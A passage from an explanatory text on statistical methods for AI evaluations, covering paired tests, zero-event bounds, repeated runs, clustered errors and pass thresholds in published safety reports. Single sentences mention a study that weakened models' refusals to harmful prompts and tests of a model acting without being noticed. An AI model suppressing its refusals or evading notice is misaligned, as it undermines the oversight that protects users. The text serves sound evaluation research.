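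Two rates can differ significantly even when their intervals overlap, so checking for overlap, as readers often do, is an unreliable way to compare them. For 30 successes in 100 the Wilson interval ends at 39.6%, and for 45 in 100 it begins at 35.6%, yet Fisher's test gives a p-value of about 0.04.

### When both systems face the same items

Fisher's test assumes that the two sets of trials are unrelated. If two models answer the same questions, the test ignores useful information, because some questions are hard or easy for both models. A *paired test*, such as the sign test from the previous section, compares the models question by question and uses only the questions on which they disagree.

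Suppose model A solves 12 of 30 problems and model B solves 18. Fisher's test gives a p-value of about 0.2. Suppose the item-by-item results also show that B solved seven problems that A missed, and A solved one that B missed. The sign test, also called McNemar's exact test when used on paired results like these, gives a p-value of 2 × (8 + 1)/2⁸, or 0.07, for this 7 to 1 split.

The same totals could have come from a split of 12 to 6. Model B would still be six problems ahead, but the p-value would be 0.24. A reader who knows only the two totals can't tell these cases apart, so evaluators should publish the result for every item.

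For a single comparison on the same items, Arawjo recommends the *mid-p* version of McNemar's test, which counts only half the probability of the observed split. This makes the test less cautious. In the example, it lowers the p-value for the 7-to-1 split from 0.07 to 0.04. For an interval around the difference, Arawjo recommends a method by Bonett and Price, which adds one to each of the two kinds of disagreement. If B alone solved b items and A alone solved a, out of n, let

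u = (b + 1)/(n + 2) and v = (a + 1)/(n + 2)

The interval is then

(u − v) ± 1.96 × √((u + v − (u − v)²)/(n + 2))

In the example, the 7-to-1 split gives a range from a 0.5-point lead for B to a 37-point lead for B. The 12-to-6 split gives a range from an 8-point lead for A to a 45-point lead for B.

Bowyer and colleagues instead recommend a Bayesian method for paired data, which estimates the two true rates together with the correlation between the models' answers. In Arawjo's simulations, the worst-case coverage of this method was 89.0%, compared with 91.7% for the Bonett-Price interval. When the systems did not differ, the Bayesian method falsely detected a difference in 2.3% of cases and Bonett-Price in 1.2%, both well under the permitted 5%. The Bayesian method detected 24.4% of real differences, compared with 20.4% for Bonett-Price. Bonett-Price is the better choice for someone who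 mainly wants to avoid false claims of improvement, and it takes far less computing time. A developer who is screening many small changes and will retest the promising ones may prefer the Bayesian method.

Pairing helps only when the models tend to succeed and fail on the same items. They usually do, but Bowyer and colleagues point out that a paired comparison could be less precise than an unpaired one if one model were strong exactly where the other was weak. Pairing is also impossible for the network range, because run 4 of one version doesn't correspond to any particular run of the other.

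### What zero successes can show

When evaluators count events such as false positives or harmful answers, they often hope to find none. Zero events in n trials give a measured rate of 0%, but the true rate may still be well above zero.

An upper limit is easy to derive. If each trial produces the event with probability p, the chance of no events in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper limit is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

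(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If the true rate were above the limit, a result of zero would have a probability below 5%. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −3.00. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the limit is approximately 3/n, a simpler formula known as the *rule of three*. It works well from about 30 trials, where it gives 10% and the exact limit is 9.5%. On ten trials it gives 30%, compared with an exact 25.9%.

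These are one-sided limits, with all the 5% risk of error on the upper side. A two-sided 95% interval allows 2.5% on each side, so its upper limit is higher, at roughly 3.7/n. This is why the Clopper-Pearson interval for 0 of 10 in the first table ends at 30.8% rather than 25.9%.

Lindsey's concept-injection experiment had no false positives in 100 control trials, so the upper limit for the false positive rate is 3.0%. In similar experiments, Lederman and Mahowald found none in 30 control trials in one case and none in 50 in another, so the upper limits are 9.5% and 5.8%. Only Lindsey's controls rule out a false positive rate of 5%.

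The number of control trials therefore matters for any claim of detection. Suppose a model reports an injected concept in 5 of 50 trials. If it also reports the concept in 0 of 30 control trials, Fisher's test gives a p-value of 0.15, so the five detections could easily be false alarms. With 0 of 100 control trials, the p-value is 0.004. An evaluator who uses nearly all the trials for injections and only a few for controls may be unable to show that the detections are real.

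### Bounding one rate and comparing two

Red-teamers try to make a model produce harmful output. When they fail, they often report this as evidence that the model is safe, or safer than the previous one. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) shows that these two claims require very different numbers of prompts.

AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. If a model gives no harmful answers to them, the one-sided 95% upper limit on its harm rate is 0.57%, or about 1 in 174. Ruling out a harm rate of 1% takes 299 prompts with no harmful answers, since a model with that rate would pass all of them just under 5% of the time. Ruling out a rate of 0.1% takes 2,995. A model with that rate would pass all 520 AdvBench prompts 59% of the time.

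The second claim, about a difference, is much harder to support. Kaur calculated the power of eight existing test suites to detect a fall in the harm rate from 1% to 0.5%. The power was 14.9% with 250 prompts, the size of the smallest suite, 22.6% with AdvBench's 520, and 59.3% with 2,100, the size of the largest. A power of 80% would take about 3,679 prompts for each model, or 4,670 with a two-sided test. The comparison therefore needs more than 7,000 prompts across the two models, about 25 times as many as ruling out a harm rate of 1% for a single model.

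When harm is rare, a halved rate is hard to detect because the expected counts are so small. On 520 prompts, a model with a harm rate of 1% produces 5.2 harmful answers on average, and a model with half that rate produces 2.6. The expected difference of 2.6 answers is smaller than the standard deviation due to chance, which is about 2.8. Common harms are easier to compare, and at a starting rate of 8%, four of the eight suites had enough power to detect a halving.

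These calculations assume the harm rates, and not all the suites measure harm. XSTest (250 prompts) tests whether a model refuses safe requests, and SafetyBench (2,100 prompts) consists of multiple-choice questions. The power figures are therefore better evidence of what a given number of prompts can detect than of each suite's quality.

How well a clean result distinguishes between two possible harm rates also depends on how rare the harm is. A model with a harm rate of 0.5% is about 14 times more likely than one with a rate of 1% to give no harmful answers to 520 prompts, so that result is strong evidence for the lower rate. If the two possible rates are 0.05% and 0.1%, the same result is only 1.3 times more likely under the lower rate, and the evaluator learns almost nothing about which is right.

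These limits all assume independent trials, but many benchmarks contain clusters of prompts built from the same template. Kaur estimates that a benchmark with 25 prompts per template, and a correlation of only 0.1 between results from the same template, provides about as much information as one with 29% as many independent prompts. Similarly, a hundred messages from a human attacker count as one trial if each is adapted to the previous answer.

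Evaluators also have to report what they counted as a trial. Anthropic's documentation for Claude 2, an older model, described a test with 328 prompts, four of which led to a response that was more harmful than a standard refusal. That is 1.2% of prompts, with a Clopper-Pearson interval from 0.33% to 3.09%. But Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in all, and didn't report how many of those were harmful. The number could be anywhere from 4 to 20, so the rate per response, which is what matters to users, is between 0.2% and 1.2% before allowing for chance.

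## Does running the same items many times make up for having few of them?

Running 30 items eight times gives 240 trials, but they provide less information than running 240 different items once, because a system tends to succeed and fail on the same items each time. How much less depends on which of NIST's two targets the evaluator wants to estimate: benchmark accuracy, on these 30 items, or generalized accuracy, across the wider population of similar items. The same 240 results have a different standard error for each target. The full report on this distinction is *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), which tested 22 language models on three benchmarks.

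### Variation between items and within them

Suppose a test has I items and the evaluator runs each one R times. Item i has its own success probability, pᵢ, so a single run of it has variance pᵢ(1 − pᵢ). Let W, the *within-item variance*, be the average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) over the items. Averaging over I × R independent runs divides W by I × R:

variance for the fixed set of items = W/(I × R)

If the items are a random sample from a larger population, a different sample might have been easier or harder. Let B, the *between-item variance*, be the variance of pᵢ across the population. Averaging over I items divides it by I, and the two sources of variation add up:

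variance for the population = B/I + W/(I × R)

More runs per item reduce only the second term, the variance between runs of the same item, while more items reduce both terms. The first term, the variance from sampling items, drops out when the set of items is fixed, because a repeat of the evaluation would use the same items.

B and W always add up to p(1 − p), where p is the population average. With one run per item, the second formula therefore becomes p(1 − p)/I, the ordinary binomial variance.

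Two tests with the same average score can have very different values of B and W. NIST gives the example of two tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning tests, on which a group of models averaged about 83%. In one task the models solve word problems about tables of data, and in the other they judge whether arguments are logically valid. On the table task, the models answered each question more consistently, but their scores varied more from question to question. Extra runs would therefore help more on the logic task.

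### Thirty items, eight runs

Suppose, for example, that the items' success probabilities follow a Beta(0.5, 0.5) distribution, which is U-shaped with a mean of 50%. About two-fifths of the items then have a success probability below 10% or above 90%. The between-item and within-item variances are both 0.125.

| Test | Target | Variance | Standard error, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 items, one run each | Population | 0.125/30 + 0.125/30 | 9.1 |
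| 30 items, eight runs each | Population | 0.125/30 + 0.125/240 | 6.8 |
| 240 items, one run each | Population | 0.125/240 + 0.125/240 | 3.2 |
| 30 items, eight runs each | The same 30 items | 0.125/240 | 2.3 |

The last three rows all have 240 trials and a step of 1/240, or 0.4 points, yet the largest standard error is three times the smallest. Running 30 items eight times estimates the population rate about as precisely as 53 independent trials would. Even an unlimited number of runs would only lower the standard error from 6.8 to 6.5 points, because there would still be just 30 items.

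Running a small set of questions many times is common in research on mathematical reasoning. Li, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models*, sampled eight responses to each question from the AIME exams of 2024, 2025 and 2026. Xu, Lan and colleagues (2025), in *Stepwise Think-Critique*, report AIME 2024 scores of 17.5%, 18.3% and 27.9% for three versions of a model. AIME 2024 has 30 questions, and eight runs per question is the smallest number that fits all three scores, which would then be 42, 44 and 67 correct answers out of 240. A reader who saw only the decimals might think the test had hundreds of questions.

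### How much scores vary from run to run

A *random seed* is the number that starts a computer's random number generator, so changing it usually changes a model's answers. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) ran nine small open models with 20 seeds on three mathematics tests. Scores varied by 5 to 15 percentage points between seeds, and varied most on AIME 2024, where each of the 30 questions is worth 3.3 points.

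These figures are too large to be standard deviations, as the paper calls them. The standard deviation of a score on 30 independent answers can't exceed √(0.25/30), or 9.1 points. The figures are more likely the gap between a model's best and worst runs. Over 20 runs, this gap is typically about 3.7 standard deviations, so a 15-point gap would mean a standard deviation of about 4 points.

That variation is still large enough to be mistaken for progress. When Hochlehnert and colleagues retested several published methods for improving a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the gains on AIME 2024 were within the original model's chance variation. They recommend averaging at least ten runs. In the Beta example, ten runs would reduce the standard error for the same 30 items from 6.5 points to 2.0, but for the population of items only from 9.1 to 6.8. Averaging ten runs therefore helps much more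 with comparing two models on AIME 2024 than with estimating mathematical ability in general.

Fewer runs leave considerable noise even on a fixed test. The *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (Abdin, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reports that two averages of five runs could differ by 5 to 10 points on AIME, both for the report's own models and for those of OpenAI and DeepSeek. The formula predicts gaps of roughly this size. In the Beta example, the difference between two such averages has a standard deviation of 4.1 points, so two averages for the same model would differ by more than 8 points about one time in 20.

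Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, measured this variation in 16 models on 99 recent programming problems from the website LeetCode, with five runs per problem. On average, a model passed all five runs or failed all five on 79.7% of the problems. The within-item variances they report imply that a model's score on the 99 problems had a standard deviation of only 1 to 3 points between runs. Scores can also vary between runs on larger tests. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) repeats a finding from 60,000 attempts at SWE-bench Verified tasks, in which single-run scores varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points, or as many as 30 of the 500 tasks.

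Repeating a test on one computer with the same settings also misses some sources of variation. Hochlehnert and colleagues ran the same models on five computing systems with different hardware, and one model's AIME 2024 score varied by up to 8 points. Changing the *temperature*, which controls how randomly a model chooses tokens, moved scores by up to 15 points. An evaluator could run a model a thousand times at one temperature and get a precise score that another laboratory couldn't reproduce at a different temperature.

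### Why pooling the answers gives the wrong interval

Pooling repeated runs, which means treating 30 items run eight times as 240 independent trials, gives the wrong interval for both targets.

Suppose a model attempts ten items four times each. It solves five every time, fails three every time, and solves the other two twice each. That makes 24 successes in 40 trials, or 60%, and the pooled standard error is √(0.6 × 0.4/40), or 7.7 points.

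For the population, the evaluator should average each item's four runs and treat the ten averages as the data, as Miller (2024) recommends in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*. Five of the averages are 100%, three are 0% and two are 50%. Their standard deviation is 45.9 points, and dividing by √10 gives a standard error of 14.5 points.

For the same ten items, only the variation between runs matters. An unbiased estimate of one item's within-item variance is

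[R/(R − 1)] × (measured rate) × (1 − measured rate)

This is 4/3 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.33 for each of the two inconsistent items and zero for the other eight, so W is about 0.067. The standard error is √(0.067/40), or 4.1 points. The pooled standard error of 7.7 points is about half the correct value for the population and nearly twice the correct value for the fixed set.

Zhou and colleagues found almost the same ratios in real data. Across the 14 models with comparable settings (two others were excluded), the pooled interval was too narrow for new problems by a median factor of 2.05 and too wide for the fixed set by a median factor of 1.96. For GPT-4.1, which passed 59.6% of its runs, the pooled interval was 8.6 points wide, but it should have been 18.2 points wide for new problems and 4.1 for the 99 problems in the test. In simulations based on three of the models, pooled 95% intervals contained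 the population average only 60% to 72% of the time, but contained the fixed-set average almost every time.

Whether one model counts as better than another can depend on whether the comparison is about the tested problems or new ones. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite passed 69.1% of its runs on 99 LeetCode problems, and Qwen-Plus passed 63.6%. On those problems, the variation between runs gives the difference a standard error of about 1.6 points, so Flash-Lite was ahead by somewhere between 2 and 9 points. For new LeetCode problems, Zhou and colleagues could not separate the two models at the 95% level, even with a paired comparison. The order was similarly uncertain for new problems in 12 of the 15 pairs of neighbours in the ranking.

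Ye (2026), in *Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation*, cites these ratios and describes the extreme case. If a model always solves half the items and never solves the other half, it scores exactly 50% in every run. Its score on the fixed set has no chance variation, yet a pooled interval would still have a positive width. Estimating the same model's success rate on the population of items is as hard as possible, because each item is in effect a single coin toss, however often the evaluator runs it.

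Ye's own method estimates more detailed quantities for a fixed set of items, such as the share a model solves at least half the time. It calculates how much the counts would vary under every possible distribution of success probabilities across the items, and keeps the distributions that fit the observed counts. The interval is the range of values that these distributions give. Its coverage is guaranteed for any number of items and runs, but the interval is wide. On two mathematics tests with fewer than 40 items, the intervals were 30 to 40 points wide even with 128 runs per item. A common shortcut is to treat each item's measured rate as its true rate and apply the bootstrap. In Ye's simulations, the resulting intervals had too little coverage in 41 of 135 settings.

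Even for the fixed set, repeated runs can't fully answer some questions. If a model fails an item in all eight runs, the one-sided 95% upper limit for its success probability on that item is still 31%. Ye therefore gives only a lower limit for the share of items that a model can ever solve.

A paper can avoid much of this confusion by stating which variation its intervals cover. *CodeLift* (2026), which compares ways of training coding models, sampled eight attempts at each programming issue and calculated its intervals by resampling the issues. It states that these intervals measure variation across issues, with the trained models and the sampled attempts held fixed. The intervals cover slightly more than that, because each issue's average contains some chance variation from its eight attempts. But the description makes clear that they don't cover variation from retraining the models.

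### How many runs are worth paying for

The benefit of extra runs depends on how B compares with W. In Miller's example, success probabilities are spread evenly between 0% and 100%, so B is 1/12 and W is 1/6. Running each item twice instead of once reduces the variance for the population by a third, running it four times reduces it by half, and no number of runs can reduce it by more than two-thirds. With the U-shaped distribution in the earlier example, the maximum reduction is half.

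Repeated runs would help even less on real programming problems. Compared with a single run, unlimited runs would narrow the interval for new problems by only 14% for the median model Zhou and colleagues tested, and by 23% for the most variable one. The gain is small because the models were consistent on most problems. That consistency may partly reflect the low temperature of 0.3, and Zhou and colleagues warn against applying the figures to tests at higher temperatures.

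Repetition can still be the best use of money when new items are expensive. For a fixed budget, the number of runs per item that gives the most precise estimate for the population is

R = √[(W/B) × (cost of a new item / cost of one run)]

If B and W are equal and a new item costs 64 times as much as a run, eight runs per item is best. Thirty items with eight runs each would then cost as much as 2,160 runs and give a standard error of 6.8 points. The same money would pay for only 33 items run once each, with a standard error of 8.7 points. If new items were free, one run each would be best. For Zhou and colleagues' median ratio of W to B, five runs per item become the best choice when an item costs about 73 times as much as a run, which may well be true of FrontierMath problems.

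Zhou and colleagues argue that the main reason to run each item two or three times is to estimate W. With a single run per item, evaluators can calculate an interval for the population but not for the fixed set, because they can't tell an inconsistent model from one that always passes some items and always fails others.

Miller advises against lowering the temperature to remove the variation between runs, even though it might take less computation than adding runs. Suppose a model's success probabilities on a test of true-or-false questions are spread evenly between 0% and 100%. At a temperature of zero, the model always gives its more probable answer, so it always gets the same half of the questions right and the other half wrong. W falls to zero, but B triples from 1/12 to 1/4. The variance of a single run is unchanged, and more runs can no longer reduce it. In other cases the average score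 changes too, so the evaluator is no longer measuring the same thing. A temperature of zero also doesn't guarantee identical answers, as *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* notes for code generation.

When a model answers multiple-choice questions in a single token, without writing out its reasoning first, the evaluator can do better than repeated runs by reading the probability of the correct answer directly from the model and averaging these probabilities over the questions. Miller points out that this removes the within-item variance completely, which sampling could achieve only with an infinite number of runs.

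### Clustered standard errors

Repeated runs of an item are one kind of cluster, and several questions about the same text are another. A *clustered standard error* allows for both. In the version that Miller recommends for AI evaluations, sᵢ is the score on trial i, s̄ is the average of all n scores, and

(clustered standard error)² = (ordinary standard error)² + (1/n²) × Σ(sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)

The sum includes a product for every ordered pair of different trials in the same cluster. If a model tends to get a cluster either entirely right or entirely wrong, most of these products are positive and the standard error grows, whereas the products roughly cancel out if the results within a cluster are unrelated.

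In the earlier example of ten passages with four questions each, the 40 results gave only as much information as ten independent trials. If the model gets six of the passages right, the ordinary standard error is 7.7 points and the clustered one is 15.5, the correct figure for ten trials.

Miller calculated clustered and ordinary standard errors for Anthropic models on three tests. On DROP, which has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the clustered standard error was 3.05 times the ordinary one, so the test was about as informative as 1,030 independent questions. The ratio was 1.88 on MGSM, which has 250 math questions, each in ten languages. It was only 1.10 on RACE-H, a reading test with three or four questions per passage.

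These tests have hundreds of clusters. The formula is unreliable with only a few, because it estimates the variation between clusters from the clusters themselves. Suppose a test has five passages with 20 questions each, and a model has an 80% chance of getting all the questions on a passage right and a 20% chance of getting them all wrong. In 33% of evaluations, it will get all five passages right, so the clustered standard error will be zero and the 95% interval will run from 100% to 100%. Overall, the interval will contain the true rate of 80% only 67% of the time, even though the test has 100 questions.

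Bowyer and colleagues simulated clustered tests with 3 to 100 questions and found that neither ordinary nor clustered standard errors gave intervals with the right coverage on small samples. They prefer a Bayesian model in which each cluster has its own success probability, drawn from a distribution that the model also estimates. Clustered standard errors work well enough when there are more clusters. In Zhou and colleagues' simulations with 99 problems and five runs each, 95% intervals based on clustered standard errors contained the true value 92.7% to 94.9% of the time.

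An evaluator with ten items can't rely on a clustered standard error, however many times they run each item. If a model solves all ten items in all eight runs, for example, the clustered interval has zero width. A cautious alternative for the pass rate across the population of items is to choose one run of each item in advance and calculate a Wilson interval from those ten results, which gives 72% to 100%. This ignores seven-eighths of the data, but when a model gives the same result on an item nearly every time, the extra runs contain little information about new items.

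## What happens when a threshold is applied to a small count?

A *threshold rule* turns a measured rate into a verdict. For example, an evaluator might decide that a model has a certain ability if it succeeds in at least 25% of trials. Because successes come in whole numbers, this rule sets a minimum count of 3 successes in 10 trials, 5 in 20, or 8 in 30. The lowest rates that satisfy it are therefore 30%, 25% and 26.7%, so the rule is stricter on 10 trials than on 20.

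"More than 25%" differs from "at least 25%" only when a rate of exactly 25% is possible. On 10 or 30 trials, the two rules are identical. On 20 trials, "more than 25%" requires six successes instead of five. A system with a true rate of 20% gets at least five successes 37% of the time, but at least six only 20% of the time.

The exact wording of a threshold also matters. In one experiment, *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* weakened five models' tendency to refuse requests. It tried up to six strengths of the intervention on each model and chose the weakest one at which the model complied with at least 30% of 10 harmful prompts. This threshold required the model to comply with three prompts, whereas "more than 30%" would have required four. A model with a true compliance rate of 30% would comply with at least three of ten prompts 62% of the time and at least four 35% of the time.

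### The operating characteristic

The *operating characteristic* of a rule is the probability of meeting it, as a function of the true rate. If the rule requires at least c successes in n independent trials, and the true rate is p, this probability is

P(k ≥ c) = Σ C(n, j) × pʲ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʲ, summed from j = c to n

The table applies this to the rule "at least 25%".

| True rate | 10 trials (3 or more) | 20 trials (5 or more) | 30 trials (8 or more) | 100 trials (25 or more) |
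|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7% | 4% | 1% | under 0.1% |
| 20% | 32% | 37% | 24% | 13% |
| 25% | 47% | 59% | 49% | 54% |
| 30% | 62% | 76% | 72% | 89% |
| 40% | 83% | 95% | 96% | 99.9% |

On ten trials, the probability of meeting the rule rises gradually with the true rate, whereas with a perfect rule it would jump from 0% to 100% at a true rate of 25%. A system with a true rate of 20% therefore meets the rule about a third of the time, and one with a true rate of 30% fails it more than a third of the time.

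With more trials, the chance of meeting the rule rises more steeply as the true rate passes 25%, but for a system whose true rate is exactly 25%, that chance stays close to half at any sample size. An evaluator therefore has to decide how far from the threshold a true rate must be before a wrong verdict matters, and choose the number of trials accordingly.

### Why a larger sample can make the error worse

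A system with a true success rate of 20% should fail a rule that requires at least 25%, but it is more likely to pass on 20 trials than on 10 because the required number of successes rises only once every four trials. Three successes are enough on 9 to 12 trials, and each extra trial is another chance to get the third, so the probability of wrongly passing rises from 26% on 9 trials to 44% on 12. On 13 trials the rule requires four successes, and the probability drops to 25%. It climbs again to 40% on 16 trials and falls to 24% on 17.

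Thirteen trials are not much better than 12, because the extra trial mostly reduces one kind of error by increasing the other. A system with a true rate of 30%, which should meet the rule, does so 75% of the time on 12 trials but only 58% of the time on 13. An evaluator who can choose the sample size should calculate both errors for the exact n and c, since these jumps don't show when the rule is stated only as a percentage.

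### When one success is enough

Some rules require only a single success. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in ten independent attempts is

1 − (1 − p)¹⁰

If a rule requires at least one success in 10 independent attempts, a system with a 1% success rate per attempt has a 10% chance of meeting it. The chance rises to 40% at a success rate of 5%, and to 89% at 20%. A system has an even chance of meeting the rule at a success rate of 6.7%, or 2.3% if it gets 30 attempts. Extra attempts always make such a rule easier to meet, so the number of attempts is part of the threshold.

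Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5 uses a measure of this kind for cyberattack challenges. The measure, *pass@30*, counts a challenge as solved if at least one of 30 attempts succeeds. A model that solves a challenge in 5% of attempts would pass it in 79% of evaluations. This measure is reasonable if an attacker can easily try 30 times and can tell when an attempt has worked. It overstates the danger from someone who needs the model to succeed the first time, and Anthropic notes that success over many attempts may not help novices directly.

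Another of Anthropic's tests asked models to design DNA fragments for ten disease-causing agents. A model would reach the threshold if at least one design was workable and got past several screening methods. No model produced such a design for any agent. If a model had a 5% chance of success with each agent, it would reach the threshold 40% of the time. Uneven difficulty makes this more likely. If the model instead had a 50% chance with one agent and none with the other nine, its average chance per agent would still be 5%, but it would reach the threshold 50% of the time.

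Requiring success on every test makes a threshold harder to meet. Anthropic's threshold for four sets of biology questions from LAB-Bench, a public benchmark, was human-level performance on all four. If the results were independent, a model with a 50% chance of reaching that level on each set would reach it on all four about 6% of the time. Claude Opus 4.5 exceeded the human baseline on three sets and missed it on the fourth, which asks about scientific figures.

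### Pass marks in safety evaluations

Anthropic also tested Claude Opus 4.5 on 45 programming problems that would take a person more than an hour each. The threshold was a pass rate above 50%, averaged over ten runs. The model solved 21 of the 45, or 46.7%. In a single run, one more success would have raised the rate to 48.9%, and a second would have raised it to 51.1%, above the threshold.

Ten runs make 450 attempts, so the threshold is 226 successes. If the 21 is a rounded average, the model had between 205 and 214, which is 12 to 21 too few. Its average was 3.3 points below the threshold. With the U-shaped distribution of difficulty from the previous section, the standard error would be 1.7 points for these 45 problems and 5.5 points for new problems of the same kind. The model therefore probably couldn't solve most of these 45 problems reliably, but it might well solve most of a new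 set. The new set matters more here because Anthropic used the problems to judge a general ability to do several hours of engineering work.

A small count can also give a clear result. Anthropic asked 18 of its technical staff, mostly heavy users of its coding tool, whether the model could fully replace a junior researcher. Part of the rule was that the model would stay below the threshold if fewer than half said yes. None said yes, though two called it a near-complete replacement, with caveats. Counting those two as yes would still leave the total seven short of the nine needed. The main doubt is whether the staff judged correctly, and asking more people from the same group wouldn't settle that.

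Two other results were much closer to their thresholds. On a set of research tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.604 against a threshold of 0.6. In a trial of whether the model helped experts plan the reconstruction of a virus, one threshold was more than double the score of a control group without the model. The assisted group averaged 0.668, which was 1.97 times the control group's score and implies a control average of about 0.339. The ratio would have reached 2 if the assisted average had been 0.01 higher or the control average about 0.005 lower. Both results come from averages of partial scores, so a reader would need the individual scores to judge how easily either verdict could have changed.

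In Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of 12 difficult cybersecurity challenges in an older set and none of 13 in a newer one. One more or one fewer success would change the first rate by 8.3 percentage points, whereas switching sets changes it by 92. The choice of tasks therefore affects the result far more here than chance in a few trials.

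Google DeepMind concluded that Gemini 3 Pro had reached an *alert threshold*, which signals that a dangerous capability may be close, but not the *critical capability level*. It defines that level by the extra harm a model could cause in real cyberattacks, so neither count alone determines whether a model has reached it. Gemini 3 Pro also solved one of four challenges that tested its ability to act without being noticed. One more success would have raised that rate from 25% to 50%, and Google DeepMind sensibly set no explicit acceptance criterion for these tests.

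### Sorting 500 concepts at 32%

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* classes each of 500 concepts as a success if Gemma3-27B detected it in at least 32% of 100 trials, and as a failure otherwise. This gave 242 successes and 258 failures. The researchers tried a range of thresholds and kept the one that best allowed a classifier to tell the two groups apart, so 32% has no special meaning.

A concept detected in 32 of 100 trials has a Wilson interval from 24% to 42%, so its true rate could easily be on the other side of the threshold. The number of concepts this close to the threshold depends on how the rates are distributed. The paper calls the distribution roughly bimodal, with 63 concepts at exactly 0% and 55 at 90% or more. If all the rest were close to these extremes, the exact threshold would hardly matter.

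The median rate was 30%, just below the threshold. With 500 concepts, the median is the average of the 250th and 251st rates in ascending order. Since 258 concepts had rates of 31% or less, the 251st through 258th rates must have been 30% or 31%. At least eight concepts were therefore one or two detections short of success.

The published counts allow a rough estimate of how many concepts would change sides in a repeat. Between 1% and 31% there were 195 concepts, or 6.3 for each percentage point. Between 32% and 89% there were 187, or 3.2 per point. Near the threshold, a rate based on 100 trials has a standard deviation of 4.7 points. If measurement errors are roughly normal and concepts are spread evenly around the threshold, the expected number that change sides is

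(2/√π) × (standard deviation) × (concepts per point)

This gives 17 concepts at the lower density and 33 at the higher one, or 3% to 7% of the total. With only ten trials per concept, the number would be about three times as large.

Changes of this size would have little effect on the paper's comparison of the two groups. Moving ten concepts with rates of 30% into the upper group would lower its average detection rate from 66.1% to 64.7%. Chance in the labels also cannot explain why the classifier reached only 75.6% balanced accuracy. By the same reasoning, only about 12 to 23 concepts are labeled as being on the wrong side of the threshold, so a perfect classifier would still agree with about 95% of the labels or more.

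Claims about individual concepts are riskier. We can safely say that the model rarely detects "silk" (0%) and nearly always detects "garlic" (100%), but not that it detects a concept at 33% more often than one at 31%. The results could also change with the prompt. Each concept's 100 trials were ten samples from each of ten prompts, which differed only in a trial number from 1 to 10. Some numbers outside that range had large effects. For example, "Trial 30" reliably led the model to report a thought about apples.

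The paper also includes an analysis that needs no threshold. A regression that predicted each concept's detection rate from its vector explained 44.4% of the variation. It correctly treats 31% and 33% as nearly the same.

### The cost of each mistake

A threshold on the measured rate does not account for which kind of mistake is worse. In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) argue that in tests of dangerous abilities, missing a real danger is worse than raising a false alarm. They recommend samples large enough to give a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that matters for safety, rather than the 80% that many researchers accept.

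A short calculation shows how this changes the threshold. Suppose a missed danger costs r times as much as a false alarm, and let q be the probability, after the test, that the model is dangerous. Clearing the model has an expected cost of q × r, and raising the alarm has an expected cost of 1 − q. The alarm is the cheaper choice when

q > 1/(1 + r)

With equal costs, q has to exceed 50%. If a missed danger is ten times as costly, 9% is enough.

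Suppose that a dangerous model has a true success rate of 30% and a harmless one 10%, and that a model is equally likely to be either before the test. After ten trials, the probability that the model is dangerous is 55% with two successes, 24% with one and 7% with none. If missing a dangerous model is as bad as raising a false alarm, the evaluator should raise the alarm at two or more successes. If a miss is ten times as bad, one success is enough, so a rule that looks too strict can be the right one. If a miss is a hundred times as bad, the evaluator should raise the alarm even after ten failures, and would need to see 19 failures in a row to clear the model.

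Gekker, Segal and colleagues (2025) write in *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* that an overly strict test can restrict useful models for no reason, and that people may have stopped trusting it by the time a real danger appears. One of their example thresholds is a model that succeeds 10% of the time at writing code that spreads through a network and causes damage. If a single success triggers the alarm, detecting such a model with 95% probability takes 29 attempts. With that many attempts, a model with a true rate of only 2% would also trigger the alarm 44% of the time.

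A 44% chance of a false alarm is high if the alarm would delay a release for months. If it would lead only to another hundred trials, a false alarm does little harm, and a sensitive first test makes sense.

### Confidence limits and an undecided zone

An evaluator can allow for chance by applying the threshold to a confidence limit. For example, the evaluator could declare a rate below 25% only if its one-sided 95% upper limit is below 25%, and above 25% only if its one-sided 95% lower limit is above 25%. Any other result is undecided. The table shows the counts for each verdict, using exact binomial limits.

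| Trials | Below 25% | Undecided | Above 25% | Chance of declaring a true rate of 10% below 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | never | 0–5 | 6 or more | 0% |
| 20 | 0–1 | 2–8 | 9 or more | 39% |
| 30 | 0–3 | 4–12 | 13 or more | 65% |
| 100 | 0–17 | 18–32 | 33 or more | 99% |

This rule rarely misses a dangerous system. If a system's true rate is 30%, the rule clears it less than 1% of the time at any of these sample sizes, whereas the simple 25% rule misses it 38% of the time on 10 trials and 11% on 100. But the stricter rule leaves many results undecided. It can't clear any system on 10 trials, because even zero successes are compatible with a rate just above 25%. Even on 100 trials, it leaves a system with a true rate of 20% undecided 73% of the time.

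An argument that a model is safe because it lacks an ability should use the upper limit. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) calls this an "inability" argument. It starts by linking a dangerous level of capability to a measurable test score. A result just below that score doesn't show inability if chance alone could have put it there. On Anthropic's 45 programming problems, a model run once would need 16 or fewer successes for the upper limit to fall below 50%, assuming the problems are a random sample of their kind. Claude Opus 4.5's result of 21 would be inconclusive.

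Vaccaro and colleagues similarly want an *equivalence test* when a study finds no significant difference between people with and without a model's help. This test checks whether the effect is small enough to fall within limits set in advance.

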